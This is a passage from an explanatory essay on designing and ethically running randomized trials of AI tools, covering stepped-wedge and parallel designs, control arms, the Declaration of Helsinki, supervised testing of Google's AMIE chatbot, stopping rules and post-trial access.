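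Clinicians had a serious illness conversation in 3.6% of visits by high-risk patients without the system and 15.2% with it. The 11.6-point difference did not change after adjusting for clinic and period. A longer follow-up, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, found that treatment with cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%.

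This is good evidence that the package changed what clinicians did, though nobody can tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the reminders. The raw groups in such a trial may not be comparable, because clinics switch at different times. Here, patients with digestive cancers made up 5% of visits without the system and 20% with it. The adjustment mattered less than in the sepsis trial, mainly because the effect was so large and quick.

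### When the AI or its users change partway through

The model above treats θ as a single number, so it assumes that the AI has the same effect from the first day onward. Clinicians' habits make that unlikely. In the Pennsylvania trial, the rate of conversations also rose by nearly 2 percentage points among patients whom the algorithm hadn't flagged. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians had got used to thinking about prognosis.

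Suppose the adviser cuts a clinic's failure rate by 0.2 points in the first period of use and by 0.6 points from the second period on, once clinicians have learned to use it. When Group B switches in period 3, its rate falls by 0.2 points, while Group A's falls by another 0.4. Compared with Group A, Group B seems to have got worse, although the adviser is helping both. Comparing Group B with the clinics still waiting gives the right answer for its first period of use, but the usual analysis mixes the two comparisons. Researchers can instead estimate a separate effect for each length of time since the switch, but these estimates are less precise.

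Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people change as they use an algorithm repeatedly. They split an algorithm's total effect at any given time into an immediate effect and a habituation effect. The immediate effect compares someone using the algorithm for the first time with someone who has never used it. The habituation effect compares someone who has used it all along with that first-time user. If the immediate effect is good but the habituation effect is bad, clinicians may be starting to ignore the algorithm's warnings or trust them too much, and a better screen design might help more than a better model.

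They also define a "skilling effect," which compares clinicians who have just lost the algorithm with clinicians who never had it. An ordinary stepped-wedge trial can't measure this because nobody loses the algorithm after getting it. In Wang and Baiocchi's design, the stepped double wedge, some people gain the algorithm and others lose it, both at staggered times, while two further groups have it always or never. Researchers could answer more questions with this design than with the network's schedule, but not everyone would end the trial with the AI. The design also assumes that the algorithm doesn't change.

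If the vendor updates the adviser after period 3, the stepped-wedge trial has a serious problem. The old version accounts for 15 clinic-periods and the new one for 35, but the trial can directly compare the new version with no AI only in period 4, when 15 clinics have it and five have nothing. In period 5 every clinic has it. The parallel trial would compare ten clinics using the new version with ten using no AI in both periods. Freezing the model avoids the problem, but a stepped-wedge trial often takes longer than a parallel one, which makes it harder to keep an old version in use until the end.

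The people running the rollout may be tempted to improve it as they go. Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015), in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, interviewed researchers on six such evaluations in public health. In Burkina Faso, a team introducing health insurance adjusted its publicity campaign between steps and told villages still waiting that the scheme would run better by the time it reached them. Researchers in a British trial of safer prescribing could see from the data whether their program was working, so they wrote down in advance what they would do at each point to stop themselves from tinkering. An AI team can change a prompt or a warning threshold in minutes, so it probably has even more need to commit to a written plan in advance.

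Outside events can do similar damage. New treatment guidelines issued during a parallel trial should affect both arms alike, but in a stepped-wedge trial the damage depends on how many clinics have already switched. Prost and colleagues report that one team had to return its funding because the local health board had started a competing program.

### The ethical case for phasing in the AI

Clinicians and managers often like the design because it denies nobody a promising tool. In a review that Taljaard and Magnus cite, 51 of 123 stepped-wedge trials gave this kind of ethical or fairness reason for choosing it. The argument is especially appealing when researchers depend on clinics' goodwill, because staff who collect data for a year may reasonably feel used if only another hospital benefits.

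The case for such a trial is even stronger when the rollout has to be gradual anyway. Suppose the network has already bought the adviser, and the vendor has only enough trainers to set up five clinics every ten weeks. Fifteen clinics will have to wait with or without a trial. The director might choose to start with the clinics that complain most or have the best managers. Drawing lots instead gives each clinic the same chance of going first, without lengthening the average wait. The network also learns far more than it would from comparing this year's results with last year's.

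The first period in the table is an exception. No clinic has the adviser then, so if the trainers were ready on the first day, the trial would delay everyone by ten weeks. The researchers could avoid this by using old records to measure how the clinics did before the adviser arrived.

Real trials often mix this argument with a belief that the AI already works. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested AI that looks for blocked arteries in the brain scans of stroke patients and alerts the treatment team by phone. Four hospitals around Houston started using the software one after another. The researchers describe "hesitancy to withhold the software for a prolonged period" because it had regulatory clearance, earlier studies had found benefits and Medicare was paying extra for it. They also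 thought it impractical and possibly dangerous to randomize individual patients in an emergency, since staff might not know whether to expect an alert.

With the AI, patients reached the procedure to remove the clot 11.2 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). That main analysis didn't adjust for time since the trial began. Adding the adjustment barely changed the estimate, to 11.3 minutes, but widened the interval (0.5 to 22.1). Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, which the researchers couldn't readily explain. They found no clear difference in disability after 90 days. The fall in deaths is weak evidence that the AI saved lives, because the trial had 243 patients and the figures are an unadjusted comparison of earlier patients with later ones.

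The order wasn't entirely random either. The researchers put the academic hospital last because its many trainees needed time to prepare, and randomized only the other three. *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* describes a similar case in India, where officials and community leaders chose which villages would get a mental health program first. Such choices may be sensible, but the sites placed this way don't get the fairness of a lottery.

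### Binik's reply

Ariella Binik, who had earlier defended equipoise for cluster trials, argued in 2019 that the stepped-wedge design has no ethical advantage over a parallel trial. If experts already know that the intervention is better, researchers shouldn't withhold it from anyone, even for six months. If experts don't know, clinical equipoise exists and researchers may give some people usual care for the whole trial, so there is no ethical need for a stepped wedge.

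An ethics committee has to judge whether a trial is fair to each participant before it starts, so it can't approve an unfair arm on the grounds that every group will have the better treatment by the end. Defenders might argue that getting something late is better than never getting it. Binik tests this argument on a trial in Malawi that phased in ready-to-use food for malnourished children. If everyone had known that the food was better, the clinic's later switch would have been little consolation to a child who suffered complications while waiting.

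Binik argues that a delay can wrong people even when it does no lasting harm. Binik's example is a doctor who loses a patient's test results, so that a needed prescription arrives months late. The patient recovers fully, but the doctor has still wronged them. Binik also thinks that allowing only delays that do no lasting harm would rule out the Malawi trial, which was justified because experts didn't know whether food that had worked in research hospitals would work in rural health centers.

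Her other main example shows how easily people assume that a promising intervention works. Researchers in Damascus phased in communication training for doctors on maternity wards, where women were unhappy with their care. The training didn't make women more satisfied overall, though it had seemed obvious that it would help. The wards were also overcrowded and gave no pain relief.

The promise that everyone will get the intervention is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies to clinics, not patients. In a Guatemalan trial of better maternity care, every district eventually got the program, but too late for mothers who had already given birth. In the network, if a Group D clinician misses a patient's cancer in period 2, that patient gains nothing when the clinic gets the adviser in period 5.

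Magnus makes the same argument about the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when some doctors wanted a stepped-wedge vaccine trial because they thought it wrong to give anyone a placebo during such a deadly epidemic. In his view, they confused their own belief in a benefit with agreement among experts, since nobody yet had evidence that the proposed drugs and vaccines did more good than harm. The severity of the disease made it more urgent to find out whether they worked.

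Binik's dilemma convincingly answers the claim that phasing excuses a trial without equipoise. It is weaker against the argument from scarce trainers, where the lottery withholds nothing that the network could have supplied. Binik accepts that the design can have good practical and political reasons. Prost and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but Binik was one of them, so this isn't independent support. They add that experts who are sure an intervention does some good may still disagree about how much, at what cost, or whether it will work with a particular clinic's staff. One researcher they interviewed said, "we thought it was good, but we didn't know how good."

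*Ethical and epistemic issues in the design and conduct* (2022) found that researchers in five stepped-wedge trials supported by the US National Institutes of Health had chosen the design for practical and scientific reasons rather than ethical ones. They doubted they could start everywhere at once, their sites differed widely, and they wanted to evaluate a program while introducing it. Magnus suspects that this last reason repeats the mistake about equipoise, because it assumes the program should go ahead. The criticism is fair when researchers plan the rollout themselves, but not when they study one they can't stop.

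The best argument for such a trial is that the decision to introduce the program has already been made and a random order would allow a better evaluation. Surprisingly few researchers rely on it. In the 31 trials that Prost and colleagues examined, researchers made this argument only once, while in 13 they argued that every group would benefit in the end.

### If the AI turns out to be harmful

Guaranteeing every clinic the adviser looks much worse if the adviser hurts people. By period 5 it is running in all 20 clinics, and nobody has analyzed the full results. If the analysis takes another six months and the clinics leave the adviser on, the adviser will affect 150,000 more visits. In the parallel trial the figure would be 75,000, because ten clinics would still be without it.

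However, the stepped wedge introduces the adviser more gradually. By the end of period 3, clinics have used it in 45,000 visits, compared with 90,000 in the parallel trial. Prost and colleagues point out that if someone monitors the data and is willing to halt the rollout, the remaining groups may never be exposed to a harmful intervention. A serious fault that shows up within weeks, such as dangerous drug doses, would therefore do less damage under the stepped schedule. A rare or slow harm would do more damage, since the trial is unlikely to detect it before the last clinics switch.

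The sepsis trial had this difficulty. Along with the lower adjusted death rate, Critical Care Reviews lists more patients starting dialysis and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often causes illness after antibiotic treatment. The increases may be side effects of treating more people aggressively, or effects of the pandemic that the adjustment didn't remove. Under the trial's schedule, every group of wards already had the alert by the time anyone could weigh the increases against the benefit.

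A useless tool causes a milder version of the problem. *Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care* (Barwise, Strechen and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of machine learning to find Mayo Clinic patients with complex illnesses who preferred a language other than English. Staff then messaged the patients' nurses to suggest an in-person interpreter. The trial covered 35 hospital units and 1,421 admissions, and found practically no difference in how soon patients saw an interpreter (hazard ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.29). The messages probably did little harm beyond interrupting nurses, but a design that ends with every unit using the tool commits a hospital to it before the hospital learns whether it works.

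Turning the adviser off may be hard, especially if the network has signed a long contract or clinicians have lost some of their old skills. If Agweyu and colleagues' trial had produced bad results, half the clinicians could have carried on as before.

### When to phase it in and when to keep a control arm

The stepped wedge has a statistical advantage over a simple parallel trial of whole clinics. Each clinic provides data both with and without the AI, so permanent differences between clinics matter much less. With 20 clinics and an intracluster correlation of 0.02, a simple parallel trial couldn't reliably detect a fall in failures from 5% to 4%. Under the model given earlier, the stepped-wedge trial would estimate the AI's effect with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, easily small enough to detect that fall.

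But a parallel trial gets most of the same advantage if it first observes all the clinics without AI. Suppose the network does this for two periods, then gives the adviser to ten clinics for the remaining three. The standard error would be about 0.15 points, and the trial would use the adviser in 90,000 visits instead of 150,000. Taljaard and Magnus found a similar result when they reworked a trial of blood testing in heart surgery. Both designs needed 12 hospitals, but the stepped wedge needed 7,140 patients, while a parallel trial with a period of observation beforehand needed 6,120.

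Both calculations assume that a clinic that does better than the others in spring will do better by the same amount in winter. If a fifth of the variation between clinics instead changes from one period to the next, the standard errors rise to about 0.49 and 0.54 points, and both designs have less than an 80% chance of detecting the effect. When Taljaard and Magnus assumed that the similarity between patients at the same hospital falls by 20% a month, their stepped-wedge trial needed 24 hospitals instead of 12.

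Practical problems are also common. Taljaard and Magnus cite 55 recent stepped-wedge trials, 44% of which had at least one implementation problem. Some clinics can't wait and start early, while others aren't ready on time. A French researcher told Prost and colleagues that the design is "seductive" but needs "extreme coordination."

A stepped wedge is therefore justified when someone with the authority has firmly decided to introduce the AI but can't introduce it everywhere at once. The University of Wisconsin's health system was in roughly this position with software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the health system had bought the licenses for clinical use regardless of the trial, and it wasn't practical to start all the clinicians together. The design also suits tools that work quickly, since a team in Zambia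 told Prost and colleagues that it struggled to say how long better training would take to reduce deaths. The vendor should agree not to change the model, and someone independent should be able to stop the next step.

Political acceptability is a weaker but reasonable argument for a stepped wedge. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the plan for a Brazilian trial that will phase AI in city by city, argues that clinics accept a trial more readily if all of them will get a tool that looks promising. If the alternative is no trial, a stepped wedge may be worth its extra complications. Researchers should first ask whether the clinics would accept a parallel trial that offers the AI to the control arm at the end. Some clinics might get the AI sooner that way, and they would know from the trial's results whether they wanted it.

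A parallel trial is better when the decision is still open, when a serious harm might take time to appear, or when the model or its users are likely to change. It can randomize clinicians within each clinic instead of whole clinics. When Penda introduced its new version, Korom and colleagues gave it to half the clinicians at each clinic and ran it silently for the rest, so every clinic had a comparison group. Where software is easy to turn on and off, researchers can also randomize days. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a trial in which AI moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue on some weekdays and not on others. This spreads both conditions evenly over the calendar, but Wang and Baiocchi's warning still applies, because a radiologist may carry habits from the AI days into the ordinary ones.

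The director of the 20 clinics hasn't yet decided to buy the adviser, so the network doesn't have to phase it in. Randomizing clinicians is still the better choice.

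## What people in each arm of the trial are owed

If the network randomizes its clinicians, about half of them will see patients without the AI adviser. Whether that is fair to those patients depends on what they get instead, which also determines what researchers can learn from the trial.

### Choosing what to compare the AI with

The public legal aid office discussed earlier can't afford a lawyer for every tenant facing eviction. Suppose 15 of every 100 tenants who use its AI adviser miss a defense that could have kept them in their homes. The table gives invented figures for five possible control arms.

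| Control arm | Tenants who miss a defense | Apparent effect of the AI | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 30 in 100 | 15 fewer | Controls lose the leaflet they would normally get |
| Web search only | 24 in 100 | 9 fewer | Controls lose the leaflet |
| The usual leaflet | 22 in 100 | 7 fewer | Nobody loses anything |
| A lawyer | 10 in 100 | 5 more | Unfair to the AI arm if the office could have given it lawyers too |
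| An older AI model | 17 in 100 | 2 fewer | Fair if experts could reasonably prefer the old model to the leaflet |

The adviser performs equally well in every row, but it looks good compared with no help and bad compared with a lawyer. The office should compare the adviser with the leaflet, because that is what the adviser would replace. An older model is a sensible comparison for a company that already offers one and is considering an upgrade. But if the old model does harm, the new one could do better and still be harmful.

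Ben Tappin gives real examples in a 2026 blog essay, *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial*. In one set of experiments, people who explored US crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did no research, but did no better than people who searched the web. In another experiment, 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness while 15 minutes of YouTube did not, but talking to an anonymous stranger online worked about as well.

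A poor choice of control arm can be bad for both the science and the participants. Tappin describes a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Their symptoms improved over four weeks compared with those of a control arm that got no treatment and was told it was on a waiting list. Critics objected that being on a waiting list may make symptoms worse. If so, the design harmed the control arm and exaggerated Therabot's benefit as a result. Tappin adds that months of waiting may be the real alternative for some patients, since therapists are scarce.

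*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines published in May, recommends that researchers specify and justify the control condition. It also recommends giving the control arm the same software with the AI features disabled, so that a better screen design can't explain the result. These are good rules for getting a clear answer, but a scientifically sound comparison can still leave people in the control arm worse off than they should be.

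### The Declaration of Helsinki

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in October 2024, sets a minimum for medical trials. Researchers must compare a new treatment with the best proven one. If nothing proven exists, they may use a placebo or no treatment. They may also give people less than the best proven treatment if there is a compelling scientific reason and doing so won't add to anyone's risk of serious or irreversible harm. This last exception allows roughly what Miller and Brody wanted in their antidepressant example.

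Therabot's waiting list would need the same exception, because proven treatments for depression exist. A four-week wait is probably tolerable for someone with mild anxiety, but harder to defend for someone with a severe eating disorder. The clinics' AI adviser is an easier case because clinicians in both arms can prescribe the best proven treatment, and the Penda trial didn't establish that patients do better when an AI checks the notes.

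People have long disputed whether "best proven" means the best anywhere or the best that patients could get locally. The experts in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* strongly agreed that researchers should first compare AI that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, with the care an ophthalmologist would provide. That comparison shows how good the AI is. But where there is no ophthalmologist, the alternative may be no screening, and an AI somewhat worse than a specialist could still save many people's sight. London's standard, what the country's health system could attain and sustain, seems a reasonable way to decide. It would allow a control arm without specialists where the country can't provide them, but not where a hospital leaves them out just to save money.

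### Whether free chatbots are part of usual care

Many people in a control arm will ask a chatbot anyway. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 24% of patients at a Boston clinic said they had already used one for their own health.

The 2026 guidelines treat this as contamination and suggest that researchers track it with activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings. That makes sense if the question is how AI compares with no AI. But the network's director is deciding whether to add this adviser to what patients and clinicians already do. For that decision, a patient's own chatbot use is part of usual care, and so is a clinician's if the clinic allows it.

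Letting people in the control arm use free chatbots makes the trial harder to run. If 24% of them got the same benefit from a chatbot as the AI arm gets from the adviser, the difference between the arms would shrink by 24%, and the trial would need about 73% more participants. Banning chatbots in the control arm would take away something people had before the trial and may find useful, and the ban would be almost impossible to enforce. Asking people afterward what they used is less intrusive than recording their screens.

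Researchers don't owe the control arm a chatbot, however. Chatbots are popular, but the Declaration's standard requires a treatment to be proven, and people in Bean and colleagues' study did no better with a chatbot than with their usual methods.

### Running the AI silently first

People in the AI arm take on the risk of a new kind of advice, so researchers should expose them to it in stages. In the first stage, the AI adviser reads real notes and researchers record its suggestions, but nobody treating the patient sees them. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a similar sequence in India, where researchers tested the accuracy of three AI systems before putting a validated one into use.

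Silent running is good at finding rare faults. Suppose the adviser makes a dangerous suggestion in one visit in 1,000. Researchers who check the output from 3,000 visits, which the network has in about four days, have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they instead tried the adviser openly on 100 patients, they would have only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, and it might harm a patient.

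But the silent stage can leave researchers with information that a patient needs. If the adviser had been running silently when Vyonne Njeri examined the baby with the heart defect, its warning would have sat in a file while the child went home. Researchers who left that file unread until the study ended would be like Freedman's doctor who fails to call the laboratory. It would be better for a clinician outside the research team to read the most urgent warnings each day and contact the patient if one looks right. If the silent group also serves as a control arm, these rescues will make the adviser's benefit look smaller, but that is acceptable when a life may be at stake.

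### Supervised use: Google's study of 98 patients

In the second stage, patients or clinicians see the advice while somebody stands ready to intervene. Google tested AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients, this way at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from April to November 2025. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, patients described their symptoms to AMIE, which asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received a transcript and a summary. One hundred patients finished the conversation, and 98 of them also saw the doctor. Brodeur and colleagues released their results in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October (Schaekermann 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, Google's blog).

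Seven physicians took turns watching every conversation live through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. They had instructions to interrupt if anyone seemed in immediate danger, if the AI made the patient very distressed, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterward, the physician who had watched talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The researchers began with ten patients, then paused recruitment until hospital staff had reviewed all the data.

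No physician had to stop a conversation. According to the March version, supervisors spoke to patients in three cases. One checked for a possible emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation had not happened yet. In coverage of the *Lancet* version, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) counts up to six conversations that supervisors corrected or added to. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* adds that a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious.

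The study is reassuring about common, obvious dangers but not about rarer ones. None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. If supervisors corrected or added to 6% of conversations in a network with 300,000 visits a year, they would do so about 18,000 times. Google also switched to a faster model after the first 50 patients because AMIE had become slow, so the study provides even less evidence about either version.

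AMIE also produced a plan for each patient's tests and treatment, which the researchers stored without showing to the patient or the doctor. Reviewers found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the doctors' in safety or appropriateness, but rated AMIE's less practical and less cost-effective. The researchers therefore found these weaknesses before anyone could act on AMIE's plans.

The next step is a randomized trial, and the hard choice is how much supervision to keep. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without such close oversight. A trial with a doctor watching every conversation would test a service too expensive to offer widely, but removing the doctor all at once would expose participants to every mistake the supervisors had been catching. Brodeur and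 colleagues mention an intermediate arrangement at the company Alan Health, where a physician must rate each chatbot reply within 15 minutes. Researchers could move to something like this before the trial, then run the trial with the level of supervision they expect in ordinary service.

### When to stop the trial

An independent monitoring committee should watch the results and follow rules for stopping the trial that were written before the first person enrolled. Without such rules, repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If a committee tested the results five times and stopped whenever the difference was significant at the usual 5% level, it would wrongly find a benefit or a harm in about 14% of trials of AI advice that has no effect.

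Suppose the network asks each patient for consent, enrolls 500 visits a week and randomizes every visit. As before, it needs about 13,500 visits to detect a fall in failures from 5% to 4%. The committee checks once, halfway through, when each arm has had 3,375 visits. The control arm has had 169 failures, as expected. The committee might stop the trial and offer everyone the adviser if the AI arm has had 119 failures or fewer, and switch the adviser off if that arm has had 207 or more. Otherwise the trial continues.

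The threshold for stopping a trial for benefit is three standard errors from no difference, and the threshold for harm is two. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, and they enroll too few people to detect rare harms, so a committee should demand strong evidence before stopping one. It needs less evidence to withdraw a new product that patients previously managed without. The drawback of the lower harm threshold is that an adviser with no effect would reach it about 2% of the time.

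If the adviser works as hoped, the AI arm will have had about 135 failures by the halfway point, and the trial will continue. By then, the clinician who started 55% confident in the adviser would be about 90% confident, while the firm doubter's confidence would have risen from 5% to 28%, so clinical equipoise could still hold.

The committee should count failures, but it should also act on a single serious one, such as advice to give a baby ten times the safe dose. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should set stopping rules in advance, but the measures listed, such as dropout and suspiciously fast answers, mostly protect data quality. Under another of the guidelines, researchers should look for harms such as overreliance and lost skills in both arms, using the same methods.

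The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI's effects. This would prevent some false claims, but a trial would need about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting an effect. According to the guidelines, a less strict threshold may suit preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group, which would include the network's.

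The Declaration of Helsinki requires treatment and compensation for anyone harmed by taking part in research, but researchers often can't tell whom AI advice has harmed. Suppose treatment fails for 20 of 1,000 patients in the control arm and 25 of 1,000 in the AI arm. The AI apparently caused about five more failures than it prevented, but researchers may not know which patients would otherwise have recovered. If they pay only patients who can prove that the advice hurt them, they may pay nobody. They could instead pay all 25 patients a fifth of their losses.

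### Shifting later participants toward the better arm

Response-adaptive randomization, which London defends, raises the chance of being assigned to whichever option is doing better. In the network's trial, the chance of getting the adviser might rise from 50% to 70% for the second half. If the adviser works, about 1,350 more visits would include it, and about 14 fewer patients would come back no better.

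One objection is that the design helps participants but harms people outside the trial, who have to wait longer for the answer. The design weakens the evidence because unequal arms provide less information and researchers have to adjust for the passage of time, as in a stepped-wedge trial. To get equally precise results, the network would need about 9% more visits, which would take roughly two and a half more weeks. In that time, more than 100 patients outside the trial would come back no better because they didn't have the adviser.

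In 1985, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs for newborns who can't breathe properly. They shifted the odds of assignment toward whichever treatment was succeeding. The first baby got the machine and lived, the second got conventional care and died, and the next ten got the machine and lived. Many doctors weren't persuaded because the control arm had only one baby, so other researchers ran more trials. In a British trial in the 1990s, 54 of 92 babies assigned to conventional care died, compared with 30 of 93 assigned to the machine. A larger control arm in the first trial might have led to more deaths in that trial but prevented some later.

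Shifting odds also raise problems of fairness and consent. People who enroll late have a better chance of being assigned to the arm that seems to be working better, so a well-informed patient would wait, but someone who is seriously ill can't. Telling people the current odds reveals the early results, but people who aren't told may assume the odds are even.

Adaptive randomization would not help the network much. If the network enrolled every visit, the trial would fill up in about 16 days, before many of the two-week outcomes were known. If it randomized clinicians, changing the odds would mean switching some of them to the other arm partway through. Adaptive randomization makes more sense for a rare, deadly disease with quick results, because a large share of the patients who could benefit may be in the trial.

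### Who gets to take part

Fair selection is one of Emanuel and colleagues' seven requirements, but measures that protect participants can make it harder to achieve. Patients in the AMIE study needed a laptop or desktop computer, and the live supervision relied on screen sharing. The study also excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints, and people whose primary language wasn't English. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits during the study, but only 39% of the participants were 50 or older.

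Some of these exclusions were sensible, since nobody had tested AMIE on psychiatric problems. But people excluded from a trial may still use the product once it is released. Two patients had to leave the study because AMIE's questions revealed a pregnancy-related or mental health concern that wasn't the recorded reason for their appointment. Patients like these would regularly use a chatbot in ordinary practice. Researchers should include the excluded groups in later stages, with suitable protection, or tell clinics plainly that there is no evidence for those groups.

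Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, interviewed 11 investigators who had worked on trials of AI screening for diabetic retinopathy. The investigators thought existing ethical principles still applied but found some hard to put into practice, including measuring social value and choosing participants fairly. The study can identify problems, but its sample is too small and narrow to show how common they are.

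One problem was that developers had trained AI on American data and then used it in poorer countries. Youssef told Kusterbeck (2024), in *Ethical Considerations for Validating AI Tools in Clinical Trials*, that fair selection should therefore include people from the place where the AI will be used. A trial in Boston can't include the patients of a clinic in rural Kenya, so fairness may require trials in poorer countries, though these may also be open to abuse.

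Patients in poorer areas may also learn they have an eye disease but have no specialist to treat it. An AI could therefore diagnose accurately without saving anyone's sight. Researchers should arrange referrals and treatment before the trial, or at least tell patients before screening that treatment may be unavailable.

The Declaration of Helsinki allows research on especially vulnerable groups and communities only if it addresses their health needs and they stand to benefit. The Penda trial seems to meet this standard, since Penda's clinics were already using the software. A trial would not meet it if the company charged more for its adviser than the clinics that tested it could afford, so an ethics committee could ask for the local price before approving a trial.

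### Access after the trial

The Declaration also requires researchers and sponsors to plan, before a trial starts, how participants who still need a treatment will get it if the trial finds it beneficial and reasonably safe. An ethics committee can approve exceptions. The 2026 guidelines recommend offering the control arm access to the AI afterward. Phased designs build this access into the trial. In a parallel trial, researchers can wait for the results, and they shouldn't offer the AI if it proved harmful. If the trial finds no clear effect, researchers can offer access as a courtesy but have little obligation to do so.

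When the AI advises clinicians, access has to go to the clinic, because patients can't use the adviser on their own. Access should also last long enough to be useful, but a vendor may retire the tested model within a year. The network could ask the vendor to promise to supply either that version or a newer one that has passed the same silent checks, at a price the clinics can afford.

People in the AI arm may also need support when the trial ends. The 2026 guidelines warn that some harms may appear only after researchers take an AI tool away. A clinician may have stopped checking drug interactions from memory, and someone who has confided in a therapy chatbot for weeks may miss it badly. Researchers should tell participants before they enroll how long they will have the AI, and should check on them after it is gone.
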